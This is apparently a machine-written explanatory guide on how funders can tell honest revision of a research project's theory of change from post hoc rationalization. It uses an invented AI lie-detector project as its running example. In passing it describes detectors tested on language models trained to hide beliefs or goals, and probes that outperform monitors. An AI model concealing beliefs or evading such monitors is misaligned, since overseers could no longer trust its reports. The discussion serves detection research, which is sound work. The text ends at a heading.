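# How to tell honest revision of a research project's theory of change from post hoc rationalization

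## What a theory of change is and when changing it is honest

A theory of change explains how a project's work should lead, step by step, to its intended benefit. Charities and government departments use theories of change to plan programmes, and evaluators use them afterwards to see how far a programme got and where it stopped. Researchers write them too, often in a paragraph of a grant application. When evidence undermines the theory, a good team changes it. But a team that would have continued regardless of the evidence can write the same revision.

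### The term and its origin

The idea of a theory of change comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. Nobody knows exactly who first used the phrase, according to the Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins*, but the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss popularised it in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995). She was writing about American programmes against urban poverty, which evaluators found hard to judge because the designers had seldom explained how the programmes were meant to help.

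Weiss's simplest example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The sponsors assume that these people lack work habits and skills and that training will supply both. That assumption depends on a long chain of steps. Young people must hear of the course, sign up, attend and learn what the trainers teach. Then they must look for work in a place where decent jobs exist, employers must hire them, and they must stay. If nine in ten participants got through each of ten such steps, only about a third would reach the end. This makes it less surprising that the best schemes she knew of raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

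The UK Government's current *Magenta Book* (2026), its guidance on evaluation, describes a theory of change in much the same way, as covering the steps, the assumptions behind them, the strength of the evidence for each assumption, and the wider context. Fuller theories of change also cover other mechanisms that could produce the same outcome and reasons the steps might not happen.

A *route* is one causal path from the work to the benefit, and a theory of change may contain several. In another of Weiss's examples, a counselling programme might help a young woman because the counsellor gives her insight into her situation, acts as a role model, or knows where the jobs are. Weiss advised following several routes at once and abandoning one only when evidence shows that its effects have petered out.

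Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, adopted the term and often say "theory of impact" instead. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety gives a theory of change for most of the research agendas it covers. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) uses both terms and lists 19 arguments for how interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, might reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Looking back at the longlist, Nanda thought it better to have a number of routes in mind than to reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". This is sensible and close to what Weiss recommended, but it also makes it easy for a researcher to replace a route that fails with another from the list.

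### Why projects revise

In this report, *revision* of a research project's theory of change means replacing the claimed route, or giving several routes different weights, while the work or the team continues. Smaller repairs happen all the time. The team running a mental health and disability programme in Ghana reviewed its theory of change after six months, in July 2020, and added technical assistance to civil society groups, which the team now thought necessary. A fuller review followed midway through the programme. *Acceptability and perceived impact of a mental health and disability programme* (2025) reports that the long-term outcomes stayed the same throughout. The UK Government tells evaluators to keep developing the theory of change as new evidence arrives.

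Replacing the route altogether is a bigger step, but it can be just as reasonable, for example when the world changes. AE Studio, a consulting business, first planned to put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, which would enhance human abilities and so help people solve alignment. It later came to expect advanced AI sooner, which left less time for such an indirect plan, so it moved its effort to technical alignment research.

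In other projects, a step in the theory of change fails. If the trainees learn their trade but no local employer is hiring, better teaching will not help, and the sponsors might do more good by creating jobs.

The work may also turn up something more valuable than what the team was looking for. Developers of lie detectors for language models often test them on models that researchers have trained to conceal something. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they asserted. If a model did not believe the opposite, it was not lying, and a detector that found no lie may have been right. A team that learned this halfway through building a detector could well decide that better test models would be more valuable than another detector. Some teams announce such changes, as Nanda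 did for a group of interpretability researchers in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

An outsider can judge a revision only if the earlier account was written down, and often little of it was. *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 62 papers. In 27 of them the theory of change was developed before the programme, in 12 it was developed retrospectively, and in 20 the timing was not reported. Of the 44 papers that set out a theory, 7 included its assumptions. Only 4 of the 62 identified a point at which the theory had failed. A retrospective theory is not in itself dishonest, since the evaluators may have arrived late, but results that were already available when the theory was written cannot count as a test of it.

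### When revision becomes rationalization

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, point out that post hoc reasoning, in which the reasons come after the conclusion, is often permissible. Suppose an ice cream manufacturers' group publishes a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream lengthens life. A reader may fairly assume the study is flawed and look for the flaw. The reader favoured that conclusion before finding the flaw, but had good grounds for doing so. Likewise, a researcher with good grounds for thinking a line of work valuable may search afterwards for a precise account of why.

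*Rationalization* is a search for reasons to support a conclusion that a person already favours, where a distorting factor biases the search. A *distorting factor* is something that makes the person favour the conclusion without being evidence for it. In one published example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that the seller is a fool, that last week's papers were wet, and that almost everyone keeps the money. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had watched another customer do it. She favours the conclusion because she wants to keep the $20, and she accepts weaker reasons for it than she otherwise would. She doesn't mention wanting the money among her reasons.

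For a research team, the distorting factor might be attachment to a method or the need to fund next year's salaries. Neither is evidence that the work does any good, but both are so common that finding one proves very little. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two counterfactual tests to help determine whether the factor influenced the search, which is what matters. They also allow for grey cases, such as someone who ends up only a little more confident than the reasons warrant, or someone who accepted the conclusion years earlier on different grounds.

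On this account, rationalizing differs from lying because a rationalizer must be minimally sincere. She must accept, at least weakly and for the moment, that her reasons support the conclusion. A project leader who reports that the project trained five students, knowing that it trained none, is lying, not rationalizing, and the remedy is an investigation.

D'Cruz, in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense* (2014), gives rationalizers less credit than this. He holds that they only pretend to inquire, aiming for a plausible story rather than a true one. His example is Fred, whose paper a journal has rejected with detailed comments. Fred answers every comment, saying that his work is too heterodox, that nobody could read all that literature, or that the referees are lazy, but he never tries to find out whether the referees were right. The two accounts differ on what goes on in the rationalizer's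 mind, which a funder can rarely determine, but on both accounts the rationalizer's reasons may look perfectly good. Looking for weak arguments is a poor way to spot rationalization, because a clever team won't offer them.

The team also can't settle by introspection whether its revision is honest, because feeling objective is weak evidence of being objective. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite psychological findings that people tend to regard themselves as less biased than others, and they doubt that reflection and vigilance give much protection.

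### Merit and honesty

People who argue about revisions regularly confuse evidence about whether the new route is any good with evidence about whether the team adopted it honestly. Adopting it honestly here means that reasons bearing on the route led to the change. This requires more than sincerity, since Dana was sincere enough. A team can adopt a good route dishonestly or a bad one honestly, and either could happen if the job-training scheme's results disappoint and its sponsors announce a new route.

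- **Good route, honestly adopted.** Interviews with former trainees show that they find jobs and then lose them for want of child care. The sponsors move money into child care, and more trainees keep their jobs.
- **Good route, rationalized.** The director cannot face dismissing the trainers. He collects a few grateful letters and declares that the scheme really works by referring trainees to health services. A later study finds that the referrals did a great deal of good. The director was right, by luck.
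- **Poor route, honestly adopted.** Here there is a real programme to build on. Weiss describes a welfare-to-work scheme in San Diego in which, after two years, about 6 percent more of the participants than of the control group had jobs. A follow-up at five years indicated that some of the difference had faded. Suppose the sponsors had rested their whole case on lasting employment in year two. They would have followed the best evidence available and still have overrated the route.
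- **Poor route, rationalized.** The sponsors announce that the scheme builds self-esteem. They chose this benefit because nobody had measured it, and the scheme does not in fact produce it.

A route can be sound even if someone first adopted it for bad reasons, so a reviewer who rejects a sound proposal because of its suspicious origin makes a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider the objection that honesty doesn't matter if the route is good. In their example, it makes no difference if the structure of benzene came to someone in a dream, so long as the dreamer can defend it afterwards. They also describe "basis shifting", in which a person starts out biased, happens upon fully satisfactory grounds, and from then on holds the view because of those grounds.

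But the benzene case works because other chemists could check the structure. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that critics can tell good arguments from bad as reliably on moral and philosophical questions, and the same doubt applies to research whose benefits lie years ahead. Where nobody can check merit directly, a funder has to rely on the team's own judgement, so it matters a good deal how the team formed it. Rationalization tends to leave people overconfident. It also makes criticism useless, because the team's conclusion doesn't depend on the reasons it gives, and if a critic refutes one, the team will find another.

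### An invented example: the lie-detector project

Four researchers plan to spend two years, or 8 person-years, on a tool that detects lying in language models. Here, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. The tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The team records activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, trains the probe to tell them apart, and tests it on new answers. Their theory of change is that the probe would catch models that hide something, and developers would run it before releasing a model and hold back or repair any model that fails. Arb Research lists audits before deployment among the uses of lie detectors, along with monitoring deployed models and training models to deceive less.

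After one year and 4 person-years of work, the probe does no better than a simple baseline. The team now says the project's value lies in training new researchers.

A result like this is realistic. Cooney and colleagues measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. When they instructed models to lie, the detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On 13 models that they had trained to hide a belief or a habit, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A second language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82, though partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Probes can still be useful. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes some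 that outperform monitors reading only a model's visible actions and that also detect lies about hidden goals.

The team's new claim may be perfectly true. Research projects do train people, including projects that fail. It is also convenient, because training does not depend on the probe working, and so the bad result leaves the new route untouched. The story so far settles neither the merit of the route nor the honesty of the change. Four tests help with both:

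1. Did the team claim the new route, or at least consider it, before the bad result came in?
2. Did evidence lead the team to the new route, or would it have found some reason to continue whatever the evidence?
3. Would training new researchers, taken alone, have justified starting an 8-person-year project on lie detection?
4. What observable result, by what date, would the team accept as showing that the new route has failed as well?

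## Check whether the new route was considered beforehand

If a team wrote down the new route before the bad result came in, it did not invent the route to escape that result. A team that first names the route afterwards may have invented it for that reason, because it already knows which of its claims the result has damaged and can choose one that the result doesn't affect. The lie-detector team may have done this when it turned to training researchers.

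Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this kind of timing should affect what anyone believes. Their debate is about theories and data, but much of it also applies to projects and their benefits.

### Prediction and accommodation

*State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, begins with three scientists. The first derives a prediction from her theory, tests it and is right. The second collects some evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, publicly "predicts" the result she already has, and then obtains it again. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated. But if fitting a theory to known evidence supports it as well as predicting the evidence would, she has lied only about the order of events, which is incidental. A common version of her conduct is HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known),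 in which a researcher finds a pattern in the data and writes the paper as if the study had been designed to look for it.

Philosophers have distinguished *prediction*, which the first scientist did, from *accommodation*, which the second did, in two ways. Karl Popper used a *temporal* test, which counts evidence as novel if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. This test misclassifies some cases. Astronomers knew about a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, so the test counts his explanation as accommodation, even though he seems not to have used the peculiarity in constructing the theory. Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, therefore prefers the test of *use-novelty*, which says that a theory predicts the data if it fits them and nobody designed it to fit them, even if the data were already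 known.

A reviewer of a revision would also like to know about use-novelty, meaning whether the team came up with the new route without using the bad result. The team may have had the route in mind for months without writing it down, or have taken it from a colleague who had never heard of the result. But as Douglas and Magnus point out, dates are fairly easy to check and use is not. Even the team may not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes that a theorist who already knew of a result may have tailored her theory to it unconsciously. The reviewer therefore has to rely on dates as a proxy for use.

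One argument for giving prediction more weight than accommodation is that accommodation invites fudging. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When it turned out that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This explained the weight gain but conflicted with what people otherwise believed about substances. Critics could see that conflict without knowing when the defenders thought of the idea. But Peter Lipton replies that scientists judge such problems imperfectly, especially in their own theories, so knowing that someone built a theory around a fact is a useful warning that it may contain a fudge.

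Patrick Maher gives a different answer with a thought experiment about coins. One person watches 99 tosses, which come out in no apparent order, recites the results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results before the coin is tossed, ending with heads, and the first 99 come out exactly as written. We have good reason to trust only the second person's prediction for the 100th toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so she almost certainly has some reliable method, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. The first person's recital is no evidence of such a method, because he had already seen the results.

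A third worry is about searching through many possible relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment to school. The researchers found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to turn up by chance. Picking them out afterwards and announcing them as discoveries would have misled people.

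Others think that only the fit between theory and evidence counts. John Stuart Mill said that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes explained why they impress other people too. A hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some basis in what people already know, and this extra basis makes it stronger. The timing itself adds nothing, so a mere guess is no stronger for having come first.

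Some accommodations are unobjectionable. In Deborah Mayo's example, a teacher computes the average of her students' test scores and states it as the class average. She built the claim to fit the data, but it could hardly have fitted if it were false. Marc Lange alters Maher's coin case so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them is then about as credible on the 100th toss as the person who called them in advance, because anyone can see the pattern.

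Few philosophers still defend *strong predictivism*, the view that prediction is better in itself. Many accept *weak predictivism*, the view that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or the absence of fudging. Roger White, a participant in the debate, has called the weak view uncontroversial. If it is right, a reviewer should care about timing to the extent that she can't check those things directly.

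### What carries over to claims of impact

A reviewer usually can't check directly whether a theory of change has been adjusted to fit the results. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light had one adjustable number, the wavelength. Once Fresnel had measured it, he could calculate diffraction patterns precisely, and it made no difference whether he had seen those patterns before. A theory of change has no such constraint. "Developers will use the tool" can mean one developer or all of them, next year or eventually, and a team can move to a weaker reading without anyone noticing. Douglas and Magnus argue that knowing when a prediction was made is most useful where a theory's workings are obscure, which suggests that timing should count for more with claims of impact than it does in physics.

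The worries about fudging and searching apply here too. A team that wants to continue has a motive to look for a surviving route, and there are always many to look through, because nearly any research might train people, inform a regulator, attract talent to the field or provide tools for others.

Maher's argument applies much less well here. His forecaster earns trust by being right 99 times, whereas a team that mentioned training in its grant application has shown only that it thought of the route before it needed it. To earn the same kind of credit, the team would have to predict how many trainees would go on to do useful work, and turn out to be right.

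Unlike the truth of a theory such as general relativity, the value of a route can change. A route that made no sense when a project began may make good sense three years later because circumstances have changed. AE Studio, for example, changed its plan when it came to expect advanced AI sooner. A route's late appearance is therefore weaker evidence against it if a public event explains the timing.

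Dellsén adds an argument for accommodation that reviewers may overlook. Someone who has publicly committed to a hypothesis has a reason to massage the data to fit it, but nobody can have done this if the data existed before anyone thought of the hypothesis. Suppose the lie-detector team supports its new claim with its former students' employment records, which an administrator collected before anybody had proposed training as the point of the project. Those records are more trustworthy because the claim came after them. A reviewer should still ask whether the team looked through other records first and found them less flattering.

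### How much a hidden search costs

We can work out the effect of searching with invented numbers. A reviewer reads the case for a route and accepts or rejects it. She accepts a real route, meaning one that would deliver the benefit, with probability 0.5, and an empty one with probability 0.1. She is therefore five times as likely to accept a real route as an empty one, and this number is the *likelihood ratio*. If she first gave the route a 20% chance of being real, the odds were 1 to 4. After she accepts it, we update the belief by multiplying those odds by the ratio, which gives 5 to 4, or a probability of about 56%.

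That calculation is right for a single route that the team named in advance. Suppose instead that the team can look through ten candidates after the bad result and bring her any one that she would accept. A team that knows its reviewer can rule out most of the unacceptable candidates without submitting them. If none of the ten is real, she would reject them all with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the team finds an acceptable route with probability 0.65. If exactly one is real, she would reject them all with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 0.19, so the team succeeds with probability 0.81. The ratio is now 0.81 to 0.65, or 1.24, which raises a 20% probability that there is a real route among the ten to 24%.

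| Routes the team may search | Chance of an acceptance if one is real | Chance if none is real | Likelihood ratio | Belief that one is real, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 21% |

Even the 24% somewhat overstates the team's chance of being right, because it is the chance that at least one of the ten routes is real, and the team may have announced a different one. If the team picks at random among the routes she would accept, the chance that the announced route is real is just under 10%.

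This result fits Keynes's view that the date a route is proposed is not itself evidence for or against it. If the ten candidates share a 20% chance equally, each starts at 2%, and the reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds of the announced one by about five, much as it did for the route named in advance. The late route ends up lower because it started lower. But the reviewer sees only one well-argued proposal and can't know that it started at 2% unless somebody shows her the record.

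The calculation assumes that at most one of the ten routes is real, that the reviewer learns nothing about the rejected ones, and that her verdicts on them are independent. The last assumption is the least realistic. If six of the ten are variations on "this will help regulators", she will tend to accept or reject them together, and the team has in effect searched fewer than ten. Her accuracy matters even more. If she accepted only 1 in 100 empty routes instead of 1 in 10, a search through ten would still leave her at 59%. Reviewers who can reliably tell good routes from bad needn't worry much about who thought of a route or when.

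### Reconstructing the record

The check itself is clerical work, and an outsider can do most of it.

1. Collect the dated documents from before the bad result: proposals, grant applications (including unsuccessful ones), talks, blog posts and minutes of meetings. Get them from the funder or from a web archive where possible, since people edit their own pages.
2. For each route, find the earliest date and copy out the exact words.
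3. Note how much weight the route carried at the time. A stated probability is best, but the share of the budget, the staff time or the space in the application will do.
4. Date the bad result from the day the team first saw the numbers. Publication may have come months later, and a route that first appears in those months is not an early one.

For the lie-detector project, suppose the search turns up the following.

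| Month | Document | Route | Weight at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grant application | Developers test models with the probe before release | Nearly the whole case |
| 0 | Grant application | The project trains new researchers | One sentence under "other benefits" |
| 5 | Conference talk | Developers monitor deployed models with the probe | Closing slide |
| 12 | Internal results | None; the probe does no better than a simple baseline | |
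| 13 | Request to continue | The project trains new researchers | The whole case |

The team considered training beforehand but gave it almost no weight, a detail that a yes-or-no answer would have left out.

The documents should come from the team under review. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for instance, has authors from more than ten organisations. If a route appears in a paper like that, people in the field knew about it by then, but a particular team may not have been counting on it. Documents also don't settle every dispute. People still disagree about the purpose of the early work on training AI with human feedback, although much of that record is public.

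Asking the team what it had in mind is quick but unreliable, because people tend to misremember their earlier expectations as closer to what actually happened, an error psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their answers. According to the summary in *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016), people who had thought the meeting unlikely later recalled having thought it likely.

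Later experiments have found the same drift in memory. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards how well they actually did. The shift was a modest one of about a third of a standard deviation, and training made no significant difference to it. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people rated an outcome as less foreseeable after learning it than they had before, yet their memories of what they had expected still moved towards it. So a team may sincerely say that a bad result came as a surprise and still misremember what it used to hope for.

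Asking people to set aside what they know doesn't reliably help. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the likelihood of events both with hindsight and as if they did not know the outcome. Two weeks later, everyone judged again as if they did not know. Those who had ended the first session with a hindsight judgment rated the true outcome 63% likely on average, compared with 54% for those who had ended it by imagining they did not know. A team that has just spent a month writing up its new route is probably more like the first group.

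The evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed attempts to replicate another well-known Fischhoff experiment from 1975. That experiment asked people what they *would* have thought, which differs from asking them to recall what they had said. None of these studies tested how well researchers remember the aims of their own projects. Still, a grant application is easy to look up, and its wording doesn't change over time as a memory can.

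### When the early list is too long

A team can make this test uninformative without any dishonesty by listing every route it can think of at the start. Nanda wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, for example, in good faith, spending one to three hours collecting arguments that were already going around. Its entries range from speeding up other alignment research to auditing finished models, persuading sceptics, supporting regulation and changing the culture of machine learning. In one entry, Nanda asks whether the field needs a theory of impact at all, given that understanding these systems could hardly fail to help. It is hard to think of a benefit an interpretability team could claim today that isn't somewhere on the list.

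The entries can also be so broad that it is unclear which routes they cover. One reader was surprised that Nanda had left out the possibility of extracting scientific knowledge from AI systems and using it to speed up all the sciences. Nanda replied that the list already included this under "microscope AI", the idea of training a system on a complex task and then studying how it does the task instead of deploying it. If a friendly reader who is looking for a route can't tell that it is on the list, a reviewer three years later will probably struggle too.

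A team that picks from twenty routes it listed in advance is almost as likely to find one that fits the results by chance as a team that searches through twenty afterwards. The date on the list proves that the team thought of the route before it had the results, but not that it would have picked the same route if the results had been different.

Asking for ranks or weights solves this problem, and Nanda's post contains a rough version of this too. Nanda suggested that readers score each entry out of 10, and a small discussion group did so. The group ranked speeding up alignment research first, auditing for deception second, microscope AI seventeenth, and helping rival developers to trust one another nineteenth and last. Someone who now defended an interpretability project mainly as a way of building trust between developers could say that the idea was on the list in 2022, but the ranking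 shows that the group thought little of it.

Nanda described the scores as off-the-cuff and warned against holding participants to them, so nobody should use the ranking as evidence against anyone. The ranking also averages the scores of people who disagreed. Nanda was keen on auditing trained models and doubted that interpretability tools would survive being used in training, while others in the group thought the reverse. A funder who wants weights should get them from the people doing the work, individually if they disagree, and should keep the original record. The post gives the number of arguments as 19 but now has 20 entries, and the ranking covers only 19, so the last entry may well be a later addition.

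Weights needn't be precise. The lie-detector team could have written "80% testing before release, 15% monitoring, 5% training" in a minute or two. It would still have been free to change its mind, but it couldn't have said later that training had been the point all along.

### Routes that nobody could have foreseen

Conversely, a good route may be missing from the record because nobody could have known about it. An argument about Nanda's list centred on this problem. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) rejected most of the list, arguing that almost anything one might want to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it, and that the field was trying to serve too many purposes at once. Charbel-Raphaël singled out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and asked for a written plan of what they expected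 to achieve.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was worth pursuing simply because it offered the best hope of a principled understanding of neural networks. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, similarly regarded interpretability mainly as a bet on creating new capabilities for alignment researchers to build on, and thought it very hard to say in advance what these would be.

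In the discussion under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël answered that Ngo's argument "proves too much". Anyone can compare a favourite project to the study of electricity, so the comparison doesn't help a funder choose between projects. Charbel-Raphaël thought the only way to choose was to look at what each project is trying to do and what stands in its way. Ngo disagreed, objecting that much of the post took the form "I don't see how this would help", and that nobody can see how until someone has invented the technique.

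Both have a point, and later events gave some support to each. Reviewing the post afterwards, Charbel-Raphaël admitted to having been surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked. These tools break a network's activity down into features that people can recognise. The review also named better control of models as a possible benefit that the original post had not clearly identified, and expressed more sympathy for exploratory work whose uses are still unknown. This is roughly what Ngo had predicted. But the review also maintained that interpretability had still not led to reliable predictions about future systems. That was the second entry on Nanda's list, so at least one foreseen route had made little progress.

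A reviewer can ask the team what it has learned since the start, when it learned it, and whether it could have named the new route without that knowledge. Suppose the lie-detector team had proposed building better test models after discovering that many of the existing ones don't believe the opposite of what they say. That route depends on the discovery, so the reviewer could infer almost nothing from its absence in the original application. But everyone on the team knew on the first day that research projects train people. If the application hadn't mentioned training at all, no discovery would explain the omission, and the most likely explanation would be that nobody thought training mattered.

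An unforeseen route can also gain credibility later if it leads to successful predictions. When chemists discovered argon, it had no place in Mendeleev's periodic table, so they added a column. The new column soon led to successful predictions of neon and other gases, and Douglas and Magnus take those successes as the reason the addition now looks legitimate rather than a fudge. The philosopher Imre Lakatos demanded something similar of whole research programmes. A team that identifies a route late can likewise say what else should happen if the route is real.

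### How far to trust a pass or a fail

If a route passes this check, the reviewer can set aside the explanation that the team made it up in response to the bad result. Passing is most informative when the original list of routes was short and the team treated this one as important. It doesn't show that the route works, because people often write down bad ideas in advance. It also doesn't show why the team turned to the route now. A team that listed five routes will pass every time if it moves to whichever one its latest result doesn't bear on.

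Failing this check is a reason to ask for more evidence before funding the route. The team may still be honest, since small teams often write little down and some ideas arrive late. The route may also still be real. In the search through ten candidates, the announced route had just under a 10% chance of being real after one reviewer accepted it. If two more reviewers, equally accurate and making independent errors, also accepted it, the chance would rise to about 73%. These reviewers need to judge the route already announced, so that the team can't search again.

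The lie-detector team weakly passes this check. It mentioned training in one sentence at month 0, before it needed to. By month 13, training had become the whole case for the project, and the reviewer cannot tell from the dates whether anything the team learned about training led to that change.

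## Check whether the evidence drove the change

Dated records show when a team first claimed a route, but not why it later turned to that route. The lie-detector team mentioned training in one sentence in month 0 and based its whole case on it in month 13. The team may have learned something about training in between, or it may only have needed a reason to continue after the probe failed.

### Name what failed and what the team learned

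The reviewer can ask the team to write down three things, each with a date and a document to support it:

1. The belief that failed. It should be specific enough for a test to count against it. "The project will be useful" is too vague, but "our probe will catch models that hide something" will do.
2. The result that undermined the belief.
3. What the team learned that favours the new route.

A team can fill in the first two entries truthfully and still have no reason to adopt the new route, because the failure of an old route is not itself evidence for a new one. Ruling out one option makes the others more likely only if one of them has to be right. If your keys are in one of three coat pockets and the first is empty, each of the other two pockets becomes more likely. But a research project may not do good by any route, so when one route fails, the project may be worth less than the team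 thought.

A bad result supports the new route only if that result is more likely when the route works than when it doesn't. Training doesn't depend on the probe working, so the lie-detector team's failure is almost no evidence that training works. If the team had proposed building better test models, its third entry could have been much stronger.

| | New route: training researchers | New route: building better test models |
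|---|---|---|
| Belief that failed | The probe will catch models that hide something | The test models believe the opposite of what they say |
| Result | The probe does no better than a simple baseline | A follow-up finds that most of the models hold no such belief |
| What favours the new route | Nothing that the team didn't know in month 0 | The same follow-up, since detectors can't be judged fairly on these models |

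### Two counterfactual tests

Even a good third entry may not be the reason the team changed its mind. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for whether a person's stated reasons explain her confidence in a conclusion. Here the conclusion is that the project is worth continuing.

Test A is whether the person would have stayed about as confident without these reasons, giving other reasons or none at all. Test B is whether the same reasons would have seemed sufficient for that much confidence if she had not favoured the conclusion. A yes to Test A or a no to Test B suggests rationalization.

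Schwitzgebel and Ellis apply both tests to Mitchell, a graduate student who hates Kant's writing style. He doesn't fully understand the assigned book, but he adopts the first harsh critique he finds. He would happily swap it for another harsh critique, so he does badly on Test A. If he didn't hate the style, he would have wanted to hear Kant's side first, so he does badly on Test B too.

To apply Test A to the lie-detector team, suppose all four members had been senior researchers with nobody to train. They might have asked to stop, or they might have written in month 13 that the project's real value lay in its data or its lessons for regulators. In the second case, training isn't why they want to continue. Sometimes you can settle the matter by reading the minutes. If the team agreed on Monday to ask for another year and met on Thursday to discuss what the request should say, it was confident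 that the project should continue before it had its reasons.

For Test B, the team imagines that a rival group failed with a method the team never liked, then asked for 4 more person-years because its junior members were learning a lot. The team considers whether, as reviewers, they would recommend the money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that Test B resembles the philosopher Alfred Mele's test for self-deception, which is based on what an impartial observer would conclude. Such an observer would probably say no if the request contained nothing about training except a statement that people learned things.

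Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the tests diagnostic and say that neither is necessary or sufficient for rationalization. People can rationalize and still pass a test. Someone strongly attached to a conclusion may still give it up if she can't find a minimally plausible reason for it, so she would pass Test A. A habitual rationalizer may happen to find reasons so good that she would have accepted them without any bias, so she would pass Test B.

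Honest people can also fail these tests. A mathematician who knows three proofs of a theorem would stay just as confident if one of them turned out to be flawed, so the reviewer should apply Test A to all of a team's reasons together. The reader who distrusts the ice cream manufacturers' study may do badly on Test B, because she has good grounds to expect a flaw and so accepts thin evidence of one that she would otherwise have found insufficient.

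Reviewers can rationalize too. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that assuming too quickly that others are rationalizing can be a way to justify dismissing them. A funder who needs to cut her budget could try Test B on herself by asking whether the team's reasons would look as weak if she had money to spare.

### How far a bad result should lower the estimate

Another check needs only the team's own probabilities. It rests on a principle that LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a forum popular with alignment researchers, derives from probability theory. Before a test, your belief must equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after it, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. For a hypothesis H and a test that either succeeds or fails,

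P(H) = P(success) × P(H given success) + P(failure) × P(H given failure).

Each term on the right is the probability that H is true and the test comes out that way. Together they cover every way H can be true, so they add up to P(H).

Suppose the lie-detector team starts with a probability of 0.4 that the project is valuable by its original route. If it is, the probe will beat the baseline with probability 0.7, and if it isn't, with probability 0.2. Out of 100 such projects, 28 of the 40 valuable ones would beat the baseline, and so would 12 of the other 60. Since 28 of the 40 successes are valuable, success should raise the team's belief to 0.7. Since 12 of the 60 failures are valuable, failure should lower it to 0.2. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the team's starting probability.

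The principle limits the size of the changes as well as their direction. If the team had been 90% sure of success, success could have raised its belief only slightly, say from 0.40 to 0.44, and failure would then have had to lower it to 0.04. A team that was nearly certain a test would succeed can't consistently dismiss a failure as unimportant.

The same arithmetic applies to a project with several routes. If the team also gave training a 10% chance of making the project valuable regardless of the probe's result, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.46. That chance should rise to 0.73 if the probe succeeds and fall to 0.28 if it fails.

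In month 13 the team says the project is as promising as ever, so its total is still 0.46. For that to be right, the chance that training works must have risen from 10% to about 33%. The team would need evidence a little over four times as likely if training works as if it doesn't. Perhaps it has some. If two junior members had done work in the past year that people in other groups now build on, that might be enough, and the team should say so. *A team whose total estimate does not fall after a failure must say what else it learned.*

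If the team learned nothing else, its estimates are inconsistent. It would have moved to 0.73 after a success and stayed at 0.46 after a failure, and the weighted average of these is 0.57. So before running the test, the team could expect its confidence to rise on average. Either its initial estimate was too low or its current one is too high.

The one exception is that the total may rise when somebody thinks of a route that nobody had considered, because the formula covers only possibilities the team had in mind. The lie-detector team can't use this exception for training, because training was already in its grant application. A lower total doesn't mean that the team must stop, since it has only half the cost left to pay.

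Few teams write down numbers like these, but the reviewer can still ask whether the project looks more or less promising than it did a year ago. If the answer is "about the same", she can then ask what offset the probe's result.

### Approximating the counterfactuals from outside

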